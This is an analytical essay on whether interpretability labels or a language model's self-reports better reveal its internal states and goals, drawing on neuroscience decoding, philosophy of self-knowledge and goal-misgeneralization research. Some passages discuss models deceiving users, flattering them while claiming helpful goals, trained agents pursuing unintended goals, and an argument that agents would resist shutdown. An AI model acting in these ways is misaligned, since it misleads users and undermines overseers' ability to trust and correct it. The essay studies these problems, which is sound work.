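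Using the signature to overrule someone would require very low error rates. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* tested it on data from 18 studies, six of which involved pain. It detected 73 per cent of the painful cases and correctly gave a negative result for 92 per cent of the others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who report pain at a clinic are really in pain, and that these rates hold there whether or not a person is telling the truth. The signature would miss about 24 of the 90 and correctly clear about 9 of the other 10. If someone reports pain and the signature is negative, the probability that they are in pain is

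$$\frac{0.90\times0.27}{0.90\times0.27+0.10\times0.92}\approx0.73$$

The person would be right in nearly three quarters of these conflicts. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and the share would be lower in a clinic with more false reports, but the calculation shows why good accuracy in the laboratory isn't enough to justify rejecting a report.

Single scans are also noisy. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* reports that this signature and a second one together explained 25.7 per cent of the variation in ratings of single trials. Averaging over groups of 25 trials with similar ratings raised the figure to 89.4 per cent. Averaging helps researchers studying how the brain produces pain, but a patient's complaint at a given moment is closer to a single trial.

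Comparing pain between people is harder than comparing one person's pain at different times. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* found that differences between people in reported pain did not correspond to differences in their brain activation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets with 1,046 people and found a correlation for three ways of causing pain. Their sample was large enough to detect a modest relationship, which the earlier study may have missed. However, a correlation across a group doesn't justify correcting any one person's report.

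It is also uncertain how much of this activity is about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* notes that harmless touches and sounds produce brain responses very similar to those produced by painful stimuli if they grab attention equally. The controls that Wager and colleagues used rule out some explanations other than pain, but they can rule out attention only if they were as attention-grabbing as the pain.

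The signature had support apart from the ratings, such as its response to remifentanil. Such support can sometimes justify using a measure trained on reports to correct them. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them over their own hands. Random errors in pain ratings could average out, as errors in feature labels may have done for the adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained. But if everyone in the training data played down their pain, the decoder would learn to underestimate pain, and more data of the same kind would not fix this.

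Some people, such as babies, can't report what they feel. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* applies fMRI pain signatures from adults to babies, whose brains respond to painful stimuli in broadly similar but not identical areas. Any conclusion about what the babies feel relies on that similarity.

### When people misstate their reasons

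Experiments can also show, without a brain scan, that a report is wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it might have affected the choice, nearly all denied it.

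Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. In several of their studies, observers who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If the participants had consulted a private record of their reasoning, their explanations should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

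The shoppers were arguably partly right. If a shopper looked at the stockings from left to right and the last pair seemed to have the finest knit, she did choose it because it seemed finest, without knowing that its position had made it seem that way. Her report of how the stockings looked is therefore defensible, though she was still wrong to deny that position made a difference.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their present sensations, what they are attending to and what they plan to do. Their evidence therefore gives little reason to doubt a report of pain. It gives much more reason to doubt an explanation such as "I chose this pair because of the knit", or a model's corresponding claim that it gave an answer because it wanted to help.

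### Information that the brain may not use

A decoder may identify a stimulus correctly without revealing what the brain represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

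The dictum has a reasonable motivation. If some neurons represent the tilt of a grating, other neurons must be able to read the tilt from their activity, and a neuron could plausibly do this by adding up weighted signals. A linear classifier does roughly the same thing, so it seems that the brain can read whatever the classifier can. Researchers are already wary of more complex classifiers. Tong and Pratte remark that a sufficiently complex one could seem to find a detector for a Bart Simpson cartoon in retinal activity, even though the retina has no such detector.

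Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy too, because they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the decoding of tilt from V1. Nobody doubts that V1 represents tilt, but the clusters of cells that prefer a particular tilt are smaller than a voxel, so it is puzzling that classifiers can decode tilt from fMRI data. Haynes and Rees suggested that each voxel happens to contain slightly more cells of one preference than another, and their simulations supported this. Other researchers proposed that the decoders pick up large-scale patterns in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus.

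Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, later found strong support for the last of these explanations. They used a model of V1 and then scans to show that the way a grating is cut off at its edges can entirely determine the apparent preference for tilt at the scale fMRI measures. This weakens the claim that the decoder relied on V1's own code for tilt, but the basic result about hidden gratings still holds, since activity in V1 differed with a tilt that people couldn't report.

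Decoding accuracy is also an unreliable guide to what a brain area represents. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, researchers decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ specialises in motion. In monkeys, fMRI decoding failed to identify individual faces in an area where single-neuron recordings show that the brain represents them strongly.

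A defender of decoding can retreat to the weaker claim that it provides some evidence. How much depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{decodable}\mid\text{represented})}{P(\text{decodable}\mid\text{not represented})}$$

Successful decoding is good evidence that the brain represents the information if success is much more likely when it does than when it doesn't. If a greedy classifier would probably succeed either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and success is very weak evidence. Careful controls raise the ratio by removing other differences the classifier could use. This seems compatible with Ritchie and colleagues' view, since they accept that decoding can contribute to a case built on several kinds of evidence.

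Ritchie and colleagues also consider whether linking the decoder to behaviour would be enough to defend the dictum. In one experiment, researchers scanned two visual areas while people judged shapes. The shape could be decoded from one area only when people answered correctly, but from the other whether or not they did, which suggests that people were using the information in the first. They think this kind of evidence helps but isn't enough, because an area may carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer tests based on a psychological model. For example, if people categorise pictures using a boundary like the decoder's, they should find pictures far from the boundary easier and respond to them faster. Studies have found this pattern.

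Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes two uses of a decoder. A researcher may use brain activity as a sign that someone is in pain, or may claim that this activity carries out pain processing. He thinks many studies slide from the first use to the second. Classifiers can pick up activity outside the process of interest, and one study decoded the processing of rewards and punishments from 30 per cent of all voxels, spread across nearly every major part of the brain. The settings that give the best accuracy can also make the decoder's weights harder to interpret biologically. Classifiers also don't track causes, since they work equally well when they infer a cause from its effect.

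A doctor who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is in pain may need only a reliable sign, regardless of whether the brain activity produces the pain or accompanies it. The difference matters when conditions change, because activity that only accompanies pain can occur without it or be absent during it. A signature tested on healthy volunteers using hot plates might not work for someone with a long-term illness.

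### Whether brain reading threatens first-person authority

In *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*, the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont asks who has more authority about a person's experience when a brain scan and the person's own report conflict. On a view that goes back to Descartes, if someone says she is seeing a pink elephant, nobody is entitled to deny that she has the experience, even if there is no elephant. De Vignemont raises the possibility that a scientist could know what the person is seeing or hallucinating as well as she does, or better.

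The experiments so far give scientists little support for using a decoder to overrule a person's report. A decoder trained on real pictures of elephants might detect an elephant in her visual cortex while she denies seeing anything. Her denial could be true even if the decoder is right about her cortex, because the hidden gratings show that the cortex can carry information about something a person doesn't consciously see. If she reports an elephant and the decoder finds nothing, the failure to decode faces in monkeys is a reason not to conclude much from the decoder's result.

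Haynes also points out that words and button presses convey only a small part of what someone sees. A decoder could add detail that a person left out without contradicting anything she said. Her authority about her own experience would be in more doubt if the decoder reliably predicted other evidence about that experience, such as her later choices, in cases where her report did not. The decoder would only need to be more reliable than she is on the question being asked, not infallible.

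### What carries over to language models

The worry about greedy classifiers also applies to probes. A probe meant to detect anger can succeed by picking up exclamation marks in a set of angry passages, just as a brain decoder can succeed by picking up the edges of a grating instead of the feature it is meant to decode.

A network's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of an injected concept in the middle layers of models whose final answer was that nothing had happened. This resembles the case of the hidden gratings, where the participants weren't lying. The finding doesn't show that the models have unconscious experiences, because the human experiment used reports to test awareness, and no one has established that a model's reports can be used that way.

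In another study that Haynes describes, people learned with practice to distinguish lines with slightly different tilts. They seemed to improve because they used the information in the visual cortex better, rather than because there was more of it. A constant vector improved Gemma's reports of injected concepts, which suggests that training may have a similar effect on models. So a model's failure to report a state today is weak evidence that it could never do so.

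Other difficulties are much smaller for language models. Researchers can record every number in an activation, without blurring from voxels or a delay while blood flow changes. They can also change the activation and rerun the same input, as in concept injection. This answers much of Weiskopf's complaint about causes, and it is a more direct test than Ritchie and colleagues had of whether later processing uses the information. The edits to Othello-GPT's record of the board were such a test. A painkiller also changes brain activity, but it changes much else at the same time.

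Complete recordings don't provide the right labels, however. Before anyone tried to decode brain activity, people's reports of their internal states were already better established than a model's are now. People who say they are in pain usually have injuries, protect the sore place and feel better after taking painkillers. Their words are also connected to bodies and brains broadly like their listeners'. A model learned to talk about pain, curiosity and goals from text, without any such connection.

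This limits what researchers can learn by copying the pain studies. Suppose they ask a model to rate its own curiosity and train a probe to predict the ratings from its activations. The probe may succeed by detecting whatever makes the model produce high numbers. In that case, agreement between the probe and the ratings is no evidence that either measures curiosity. In the pain studies, remifentanil and the controls gave the signature some support independent of the ratings. A curiosity probe would need similar support, such as a link to what the model does.

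The dream study's design is more promising because its decoder was trained on cases where the researchers knew the answer. Researchers can train a decoder the same way on facts about a model's input, but this is harder for goals, since they can't show a model a goal the way they can show a person a picture.

The lesson from Nisbett and Wilson applies with more force to models, because a model trained on an enormous number of human explanations of behaviour can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour without access to the causes. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about themselves predicted other models' behaviour almost as accurately as they predicted the models' own. Nisbett and Wilson could assume that people have access to their plans and present sensations, but researchers have to show experimentally, for each type of state, that a model has any such access.

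## Whether the label or the self-report has the better claim

When a feature's label conflicts with the model's own description, a researcher has to decide which to believe, often before anyone has measured how reliable either one is. She could side with the label, side with the model, treat both as evidence for an interpretation of the whole system, or trust each on a different type of question. Most of the arguments for these policies come from older debates about how people know their own minds.

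### The case for the label

If content depends partly on a system's surroundings and history, an observer who can study these seems better placed than the system to say what its states are about. Putnam similarly concluded from his Twin Earth thought experiment that speakers don't fully know what determines the meaning of their words.

The philosopher Davidson (2001) gives a more extreme example in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. He imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson thinks it means nothing by its words, because it never learned them through contact with the things they stand for. Yet it would describe its own thoughts exactly as he would have. If he is right, only someone who knew about the lightning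 could tell that those descriptions meant nothing.

A puzzle from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), also seems to favour the label. Boghossian asks how people could have privileged knowledge of states that partly consist in relations to other things. Looking inward wouldn't reveal those relations. Inferring them from evidence, or knowing them on no basis, would give people no real privilege over an observer.

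Davidson nevertheless denies that externalism deprives people of knowledge of their thoughts. A state can be inside someone's body even though we identify it by its causes outside. Burge and others add that recognising a state doesn't require identifying the relations that make it the state it is. Oscar can know that he is thinking about water without knowing any chemistry, because he expresses the thought and reports it with the same word. (Philosophers still dispute how far this goes for human self-knowledge, in debates about self-verifying thoughts, about "slow switching" between Earth and Twin Earth, and about Michael McKinsey's argument that externalism would let people discover facts about their surroundings by reflection alone.)

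This reply works less well for a model that describes one of its features. Oscar's report matches his thought automatically because he reuses the word. The model has to find words for a direction that someone has inserted into its activations, and nothing guarantees that those words will have the feature's content. Even an automatic match wouldn't tell a researcher much. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* points out that someone who knows no Spanish can still say, correctly, that by "Está lloviendo" she means *está lloviendo*.

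The main problem with siding with the label is that the argument favours an ideal observer who knows the system's whole history and environment, while the people and programs that write labels have usually seen a few dozen passages. Neuronpedia's label for Llama's contrast feature came from an outside observer and was wrong.

### The case for the report

People normally accept what others say about their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson calls this first-person authority and asks what justifies it. He doesn't think people are simply good witnesses to their own minds, because an unreliable witness loses credibility, whereas a person keeps a special claim to be right about her attitudes even after a mistake about one of them. The fact that people don't need evidence to report their attitudes doesn't justify this authority either, because claims made without evidence are not usually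 more trustworthy.

Davidson's own explanation starts from how we interpret speech. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy". He and his listener both know that he holds the sentence true, and both know that he knows what it means. So he knows which belief he has expressed. The listener may not, because she may have misunderstood his words.

So a speaker's authority about his beliefs rests on a presumption that he knows what he means. To defend the presumption, Davidson imagines two people with no common language trying to communicate. The listener has only the speaker's sounds and the circumstances in which he makes them. She has nothing to interpret unless the sounds follow a pattern. If they do follow one, the speaker's words generally mean what he intends them to mean, and it makes no sense to suppose that he is usually wrong about what they mean.

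Evidence can defeat this presumption in a particular case, and Davidson accepts that people make mistakes about their own attitudes. The presumption also covers only a speaker's attitudes, not the mechanisms behind them. When someone says she noticed that the house was on fire, she has authority about her belief that it was, but none about the fire and only some about how the fire caused the belief. The argument doesn't give a model authority about what a direction in its activations represents. It also assumes that the speaker holds the sentence she utters true, which a developer may doubt when a model says "my goal is to help".

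The British philosopher Crispin Wright makes a stronger claim, which Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, sets out as a formula. Under suitable conditions *C*, a person *S* intends to do φ if and only if she judges that she does:

$$C \rightarrow \big(S \text{ intends to } \varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ judges that she intends to } \varphi\big)$$

The conditions are that she has the concepts she needs, is attending to the question and is not deceiving herself. Wright thinks the formula is true because her judgements determine what she intends, though it could also be true because they are good at detecting her intentions. On his view, an observer who contradicted her would be wrong, however good the observer's instruments.

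For this to work, the conditions must be informative and must not presuppose what she intends. The condition about self-deception may not meet these requirements. If self-deception covers any motivated mistake about one's intentions, the formula amounts to little more than the claim that she is right unless she is wrong. Wright thinks he can answer this objection, though not conclusively. The same problem arises for models, where the obvious counterpart of self-deception is training that rewarded pleasing answers about the model's goals. A developer can't assume that no such training took place just so that the report counts as true.

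Some self-ascriptions seem to make themselves true. Coliva (2019) gives the example of someone who deliberates and concludes "I intend to do such and so", without seeming to detect an intention she already had. Something similar may happen when a model writes "I will run the tests first" in a plan. Its later output depends on the earlier text, so the sentence helps bring about what it describes, whether or not the model already had that plan. But a plan for one task is not a standing goal. Coliva (2009), in *Self-knowledge and commitments*, accepts that this type of account can explain self-knowledge only for a limited class of mental states.

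Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, explains how a self-report can be true even when the person's behaviour conflicts with it. He argues that words like "belief" and "desire" can refer to either dispositions or commitments. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, so if the behaviour doesn't occur in suitable circumstances, we should doubt that the disposition exists. A commitment is something a person ought to live up to, and she can have it even if she often fails to do so.

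Suppose a woman says she believes she is healthy, while her friends can see that she is anxious about her health. Bilgrami rejects the simple view that she is wrong about what she believes. He thinks she does believe she is healthy, as a commitment, but also has a contrary belief that she is unaware of. For her statement to be sincere, he argues, she must be prepared to accept criticism if she notices that she isn't living up to the belief, and to try to do better. These are also the conditions for having the commitment, so if her statement is sincere, it is true.

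This seems to me the best argument for siding with reports, but it succeeds by limiting what they are about.

The authority holds for commitments but not for dispositions. If a model reports that its goal is to help and then flatters its users, Bilgrami could allow that it is committed to helping but fails to live up to that commitment. A developer who asks about a model's goals mostly wants to know what it will do, which is a question about its dispositions.

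### Whether a model meets the conditions for authority

People's reports of their attitudes carry weight partly because their attitudes respond to reasons, they usually mean what they say, and they tend to act on it. Researchers can test for all three in a model, though sincerity is the hardest to test for.

Philosophers call the first condition rational integration. Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the world, not about her own mind. Her answer about her belief therefore changes with her evidence. To test a model for this, researchers could give it strong evidence against a claim, then continue the conversation in three separate branches from that point. They would ask whether the claim is true in one, ask whether the model believes it in another, and set a task that depends on it in the third. All three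 responses should change together. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about people, asking about a belief may produce a new one instead of revealing an old one.

Purely verbal tests of integration are easier to pass. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The models mostly recognised the oddity. They also accepted the sentence much more often (53 percentage points more on average, with reasoning switched on) when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

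This need not mean that the models understand how assertion depends on belief. When Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind could lead the speaker to say each sentence, the two sets of answers didn't match. Some models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were applying a remembered rule. The study shows that a model can know the rule without reasoning from the speaker's beliefs. It doesn't show that the models' own beliefs are poorly integrated, because the questions were about an imaginary speaker called Robin.

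Sincerity is harder to test because it isn't clear whose sincerity is in question. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* points out that the same model can play both a character that claims to be conscious and one that denies it. Bilgrami's conditions at least suggest an experiment in which researchers show a model a case where it failed to live up to its stated goal, then see whether it accepts the criticism and does better on later tasks. They would also need to criticise it for failures that never happened, because a model that accepts false criticism as readily as true criticism has shown only that it is agreeable.

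An improvement that disappears when the conversation ends would be weak evidence of a commitment, and most models' weights don't change between conversations. *Asymmetric Communication (2026)* raises the more basic objection that a system could report its states reliably without taking part in the practice of challenging, justifying and revising reports, which is what makes them commitments. No measurement of reliability would answer this objection, although the experiment with criticism comes closer.

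The easiest condition to test is whether a model acts on what it avows. The evidence so far is discouraging, since Blandfort and Pawar found only weak correlations between what models said they would do and what they did. On Bilgrami's view, these failures don't prove that the models lack the commitments they express. But one of the main reasons we trust people's avowals is that people tend to act on them, and these results remove that reason for trusting the models' avowals.

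### Treating both as evidence

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation assigns to it, so neither the label nor the report has authority of its own. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. The philosopher David Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings would best fit them, given general principles such as that people's attitudes should make sense of their actions. For Lewis, a model's activations could therefore be evidence along with its words.

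People sometimes treat their own thoughts as evidence in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She can't tell from the words alone whether they express a real desire or an idle thought. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that it makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. If Katherine has to interpret her own inner speech, it seems reasonable to interpret a model's self-reports too.

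Davidson derives first-person authority, the presumption in favour of speakers, from what interpretation requires. *Davidson and the Evidence for Semantics (2012)* argues that we have no reason to expect an accurate self-ascription to conflict with what an ideal interpreter would say. If so, a conflict suggests that either the report is inaccurate or the interpretation needs more work, but it doesn't show which.

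The main difficulty is that there may be no single best interpretation. Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial question is whether a language model's output is stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. If a model pursues different goals in different roles, the best interpretation may describe the roles and reveal little about the model itself.

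*First-Person Constraints on Meaning* objects that the language an interpreter describes is produced by the interpretation and is not the thing being interpreted. Similarly, an interpretation could predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model produces that behaviour. Lewis's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it allows evidence from inside the system.

Interpretationism also provides no method for weighing a label against a report. Psychologists face a similar difficulty, which Alvin Goldman called the problem of calibration, because brain measures of pain depend on people's reports. Goldman suggests testing whether introspective reports are consistent with each other and with other evidence, but there is no agreement on how much each should count. Maja Spener proposes assessing the reliability of introspection separately for each way of using it. This is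 good advice for models, especially because researchers know the right answer in some cases, such as concept injection, but not in others.

### Dividing the questions between them

We don't expect a person to know what the cells in her visual cortex respond to, and a neuroscientist can't learn where she intends to spend the summer by recording those cells. This suggests using labels to answer questions about a network's parts and self-reports to answer questions about the attitudes of the whole system. Pluralists about self-knowledge lend this division some support, since they think people know different types of mental state in different ways. If they are right, we have no reason to expect one source to be best for every question.

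The division is a useful reminder that a label describes a feature and a self-report describes the model. It works less well as a rule about evidence, because features are parts of the model, so evidence about them is also evidence about the model. Developers examine features partly to find goals that a model hasn't reported. If reports settled every question about attitudes, nothing found inside the model could count against a report. The model would also have to meet conditions like those above before its reports about its attitudes had authority.

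For goals, interpretationism therefore seems the better policy, with both labels and reports open to correction. A feature's label isn't automatically right either, because the model's description may fit the evidence better. In both cases, researchers need to find out why the label and the report disagree.

### Five sources of disagreement

| Source of the disagreement | Test | Result that would point to it |
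|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Run new passages that separate the label from its rivals | The feature is active on passages that don't fit the label, or inactive on ones that do |
| Someone misread the words | Turn both descriptions into predictions, and ask for examples | The words differ but the predictions agree |
| The state did not cause the report | Remove or replace the state without changing the text, and ask again | The report stays the same |
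| The label and the report concern different states | Change each candidate state separately | The report follows a state other than the one with the label |
| The content is indeterminate | Test more inputs, and test effects as well | Several descriptions still fit equally well, or inputs and effects favour different ones |

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, a feature's label may be wrong, and the model's state may also not have caused its report about that feature.

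A test for a causal link between a model's internal states and its self-reports must not change the text the model reads. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which prompts designed to provoke anxiety raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxing prompts partly reversed the effect. A model could produce this result from what it had learned about how anxious people answer questionnaires.

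Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, compare two self-reports. In one, a model describes the process behind its own creative writing, which they don't count as introspection. In the other, a model correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They accept this as a minimal example of introspection. A researcher can change the temperature and see whether the report changes with it, but the creative process has no comparable setting.

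Indeterminacy is the hardest to establish. Two descriptions may fit the evidence equally well only because nobody has found an input that would distinguish them.

### A feature for deception or for plot twists

Suppose an automated system has labelled a feature "deception" after reading 40 passages that strongly activate it, most of them from thrillers. Researchers insert the feature's direction into a prompt and ask the model what it means, and the model answers "plot twists". A developer was hoping to use the feature to detect deception by the model. The results below are invented.

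The researchers begin with held-out inputs, which are passages that played no part in writing the label. They choose types of passage on which the two descriptions make different predictions:

| New passages | Fits "deception" | Fits "plot twists" | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel reveals that its narrator has lied | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| A lost will turns up and changes a family's fortunes | No | Yes | 7 |
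| A fraudulent email asks for bank details | Yes | No | 1 |
| A recipe for soup | No | No | 0 |

The label fits this feature poorly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes a feature's sensitivity to something, meaning that it is strongly active when that thing is present, from its specificity, meaning that it reaches its strongest activations only then. This feature is not very sensitive to deception, since it barely responds to the email, and it isn't specific to deception either, since it responds strongly to the will. If the figures for the will and the email were swapped, the label would be right and the model's description wrong. If both were about 4, neither would fit well, and the researchers might try something like "hidden information".

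The low figure for the email could also come from a fault in the sparse autoencoder. Beckmann and Queloz mention absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. A feature for online fraud might be responding to the email instead. The researchers can check for this by looking at which other features are active and by trying several types of lie.

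Generated text helps to show whether anyone has misread the words. The researchers ask the model to write ten passages that contain what it means by a plot twist, and ten similar passages that don't. If a character's lie drives all of the first ten, the model's description is closer to the label than it seemed. If only three of them involve a lie, and the feature is active on all of the first ten and none of the second ten, the researchers have good reason to take "plot twists" in its ordinary sense.

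The developer may have misread the label too. As with "curiosity", a feature labelled "deception" can be active on text about deception without the model deceiving anyone.

In repeated questioning, the researchers ask the model 20 times, in different words, what the feature means, and it answers "plot twists" or something close to it 16 times. This shows that the answer is stable, but it can still be a default, like Qwen's habit of guessing "apple" no matter which concept researchers had injected. If the answers were scattered among "lies", "secrets" and "surprises", the model might have poor access to the feature, or the feature might have no settled content, and more questions of the same type would not show which.

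Intervening on the feature can rule out the possibility that the model says "plot twists" by default. The researchers replace the feature's direction with other directions of the same size and ask another 20 times. The model now says "plot twists" only once, so its earlier answers depended on the feature. If it had still said "plot twists" 15 times, the answers would not have been evidence about the feature, even though they happened to fit it.

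If the researchers had asked the model a different question, they would have needed a different intervention to check whether the label and the report concern the same state. Suppose they had asked what it was attending to while it read a thriller. Several features would have been active at once, perhaps including one for story structure. If suppressing the "deception" feature left the answer unchanged and suppressing the story-structure feature changed it, the report would have been about story structure. The report could then be correct without contradicting the label.

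When the researchers also amplify the feature, the model's stories take more sudden turns. In a separate test that gives the model a reason to mislead a user, it makes false statements in 12 per cent of its answers with the feature amplified and 11 per cent without. That difference is too small to suggest that the feature contributes to deception. If the rate had risen to 60 per cent, the inputs would support the label "plot twists" and the effects would support "deception", much as with Gemma-2's feature for business and war. Theories of content would then differ on which label is correct, and further experiments might not settle the matter. The developer would still have learned that amplifying the feature makes the model less honest.

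On the current results, the model's description of the feature was more accurate than the label. It passed the same tests that an outside observer's description would have to pass, and first-person authority played no part. The developer needs another way to detect deception. If the model also says that it never deceives its users, its success in describing this feature is no reason to believe that claim.

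## Whether a trained goal has a settled content before conditions change

Researchers could choose between "deception" and "plot twists" because they had passages that fitted one description but not the other. Training may not include any situation in which two goals would lead to different behavior. A system with either goal would then behave the same way until conditions changed, and it isn't obvious whether there is any fact before then about which goal it has.

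### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, which uses a simple video game called CoinRun. A neural network starts each level on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put coins in random places, the network generally ignored them and ran to the end, playing as competently as before.

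This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal that fitted its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain the term. If the agent had missed the coin because it got stuck on the first obstacle, that would have been a failure of skill. The scoring was not at fault either, since it gave points only for the coin.

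The CoinRun agent has no language, so nobody could ask it what its goal was. But the game is simple enough to make the question precise. At the end of training, before anyone had moved the coin, was the agent's goal to reach the coin or the end of the level?

### Goals that fit the training

Both goals fit everything the agent did in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of all the goals that do. They treat a goal as a reward function *θ*, which gives a value to every state of the game. If *f*(*s*) is the action that the trained agent takes in state *s*, the training-compatible goal set is

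$$G_T=\{\theta:\ \text{for every } s\in S_{\text{train}},\ f(s)\ \text{has the highest expected reward under } \theta\}$$

Here *S*<sub>train</sub> is the set of states that the agent visited during training. In CoinRun, the reward functions consistent with the rewards the agent received in training include ones for reaching the coin and ones for reaching the end of the level. They also include many stranger ones, because the values of states that the agent never visited can be rearranged without changing those rewards.

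Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to argue that a trained agent would probably resist being switched off. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. If a compatible goal favours shutting down, swapping the value of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to produces another compatible goal that favours carrying on. If there are *n* suitable states to swap with, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible goals favour carrying on, which is 90 per cent when *n* is nine.

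This is a count of goals, and it becomes a prediction only if training picks a goal from the set at random. Krakovna and Kramar assume this for simplicity, and they also assume that the agent learns a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn, so it could produce a simple goal like "go right" far more often than random selection would.

### How much variation separates the goals

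A short calculation shows why training on the original levels couldn't separate the coin from the end of the level. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in a fraction *e* of the training levels. Compare an agent that always gets the coin with one that always runs to the end. They score the same whenever the coin is at the end. In the other levels, the second agent misses the coin unless it bumps into it on the way, so if the coin is worth *R* points, the difference between their average scores is

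$$V_{\text{coin}}-V_{\text{right}}\le eR$$

With *R* = 10 and *e* = 0.02, going right loses at most 0.2 points per level. At *e* = 0 it loses nothing, and training on a million more levels of the same kind would not favor either agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. Real training stops short of the best possible score. If the highest score is 1 and training accepts any score within *ε* of it, then whenever *e* ≤ *ε*, some agent that pursues the wrong goal will score well enough to pass. The theorem shows only that training can accept such an agent.

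The amount of variation needed differs from game to game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a range of percentages in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Standard training kept producing mice that went to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10 per cent, and a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish needed about 1 per cent.

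They also tested training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and show it those levels more often. In the corner game, these methods worked even when only 1 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. They can't repeat a level that never occurs, so when the cheese was always in the corner, they helped only if they could also edit levels to move it.

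An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal is imperfectly correlated with the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a game in which the agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on games of only 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are useful. In games of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps largely stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

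The short games contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agent got points for apples and never for shields. In the long games, it collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them, but more than one that wanted them only for protection.

### Colour, shape and luck

Training that fits more than one goal doesn't always produce the same one. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that its goal was to reach something yellow.

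Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found a less familiar explanation. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either of those grids. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows:

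| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. It can detect a green line, and may go to it instead of the gem because of the line's shape. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. When the options were a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went to the line and others to the gem, and most still navigated the maze well.

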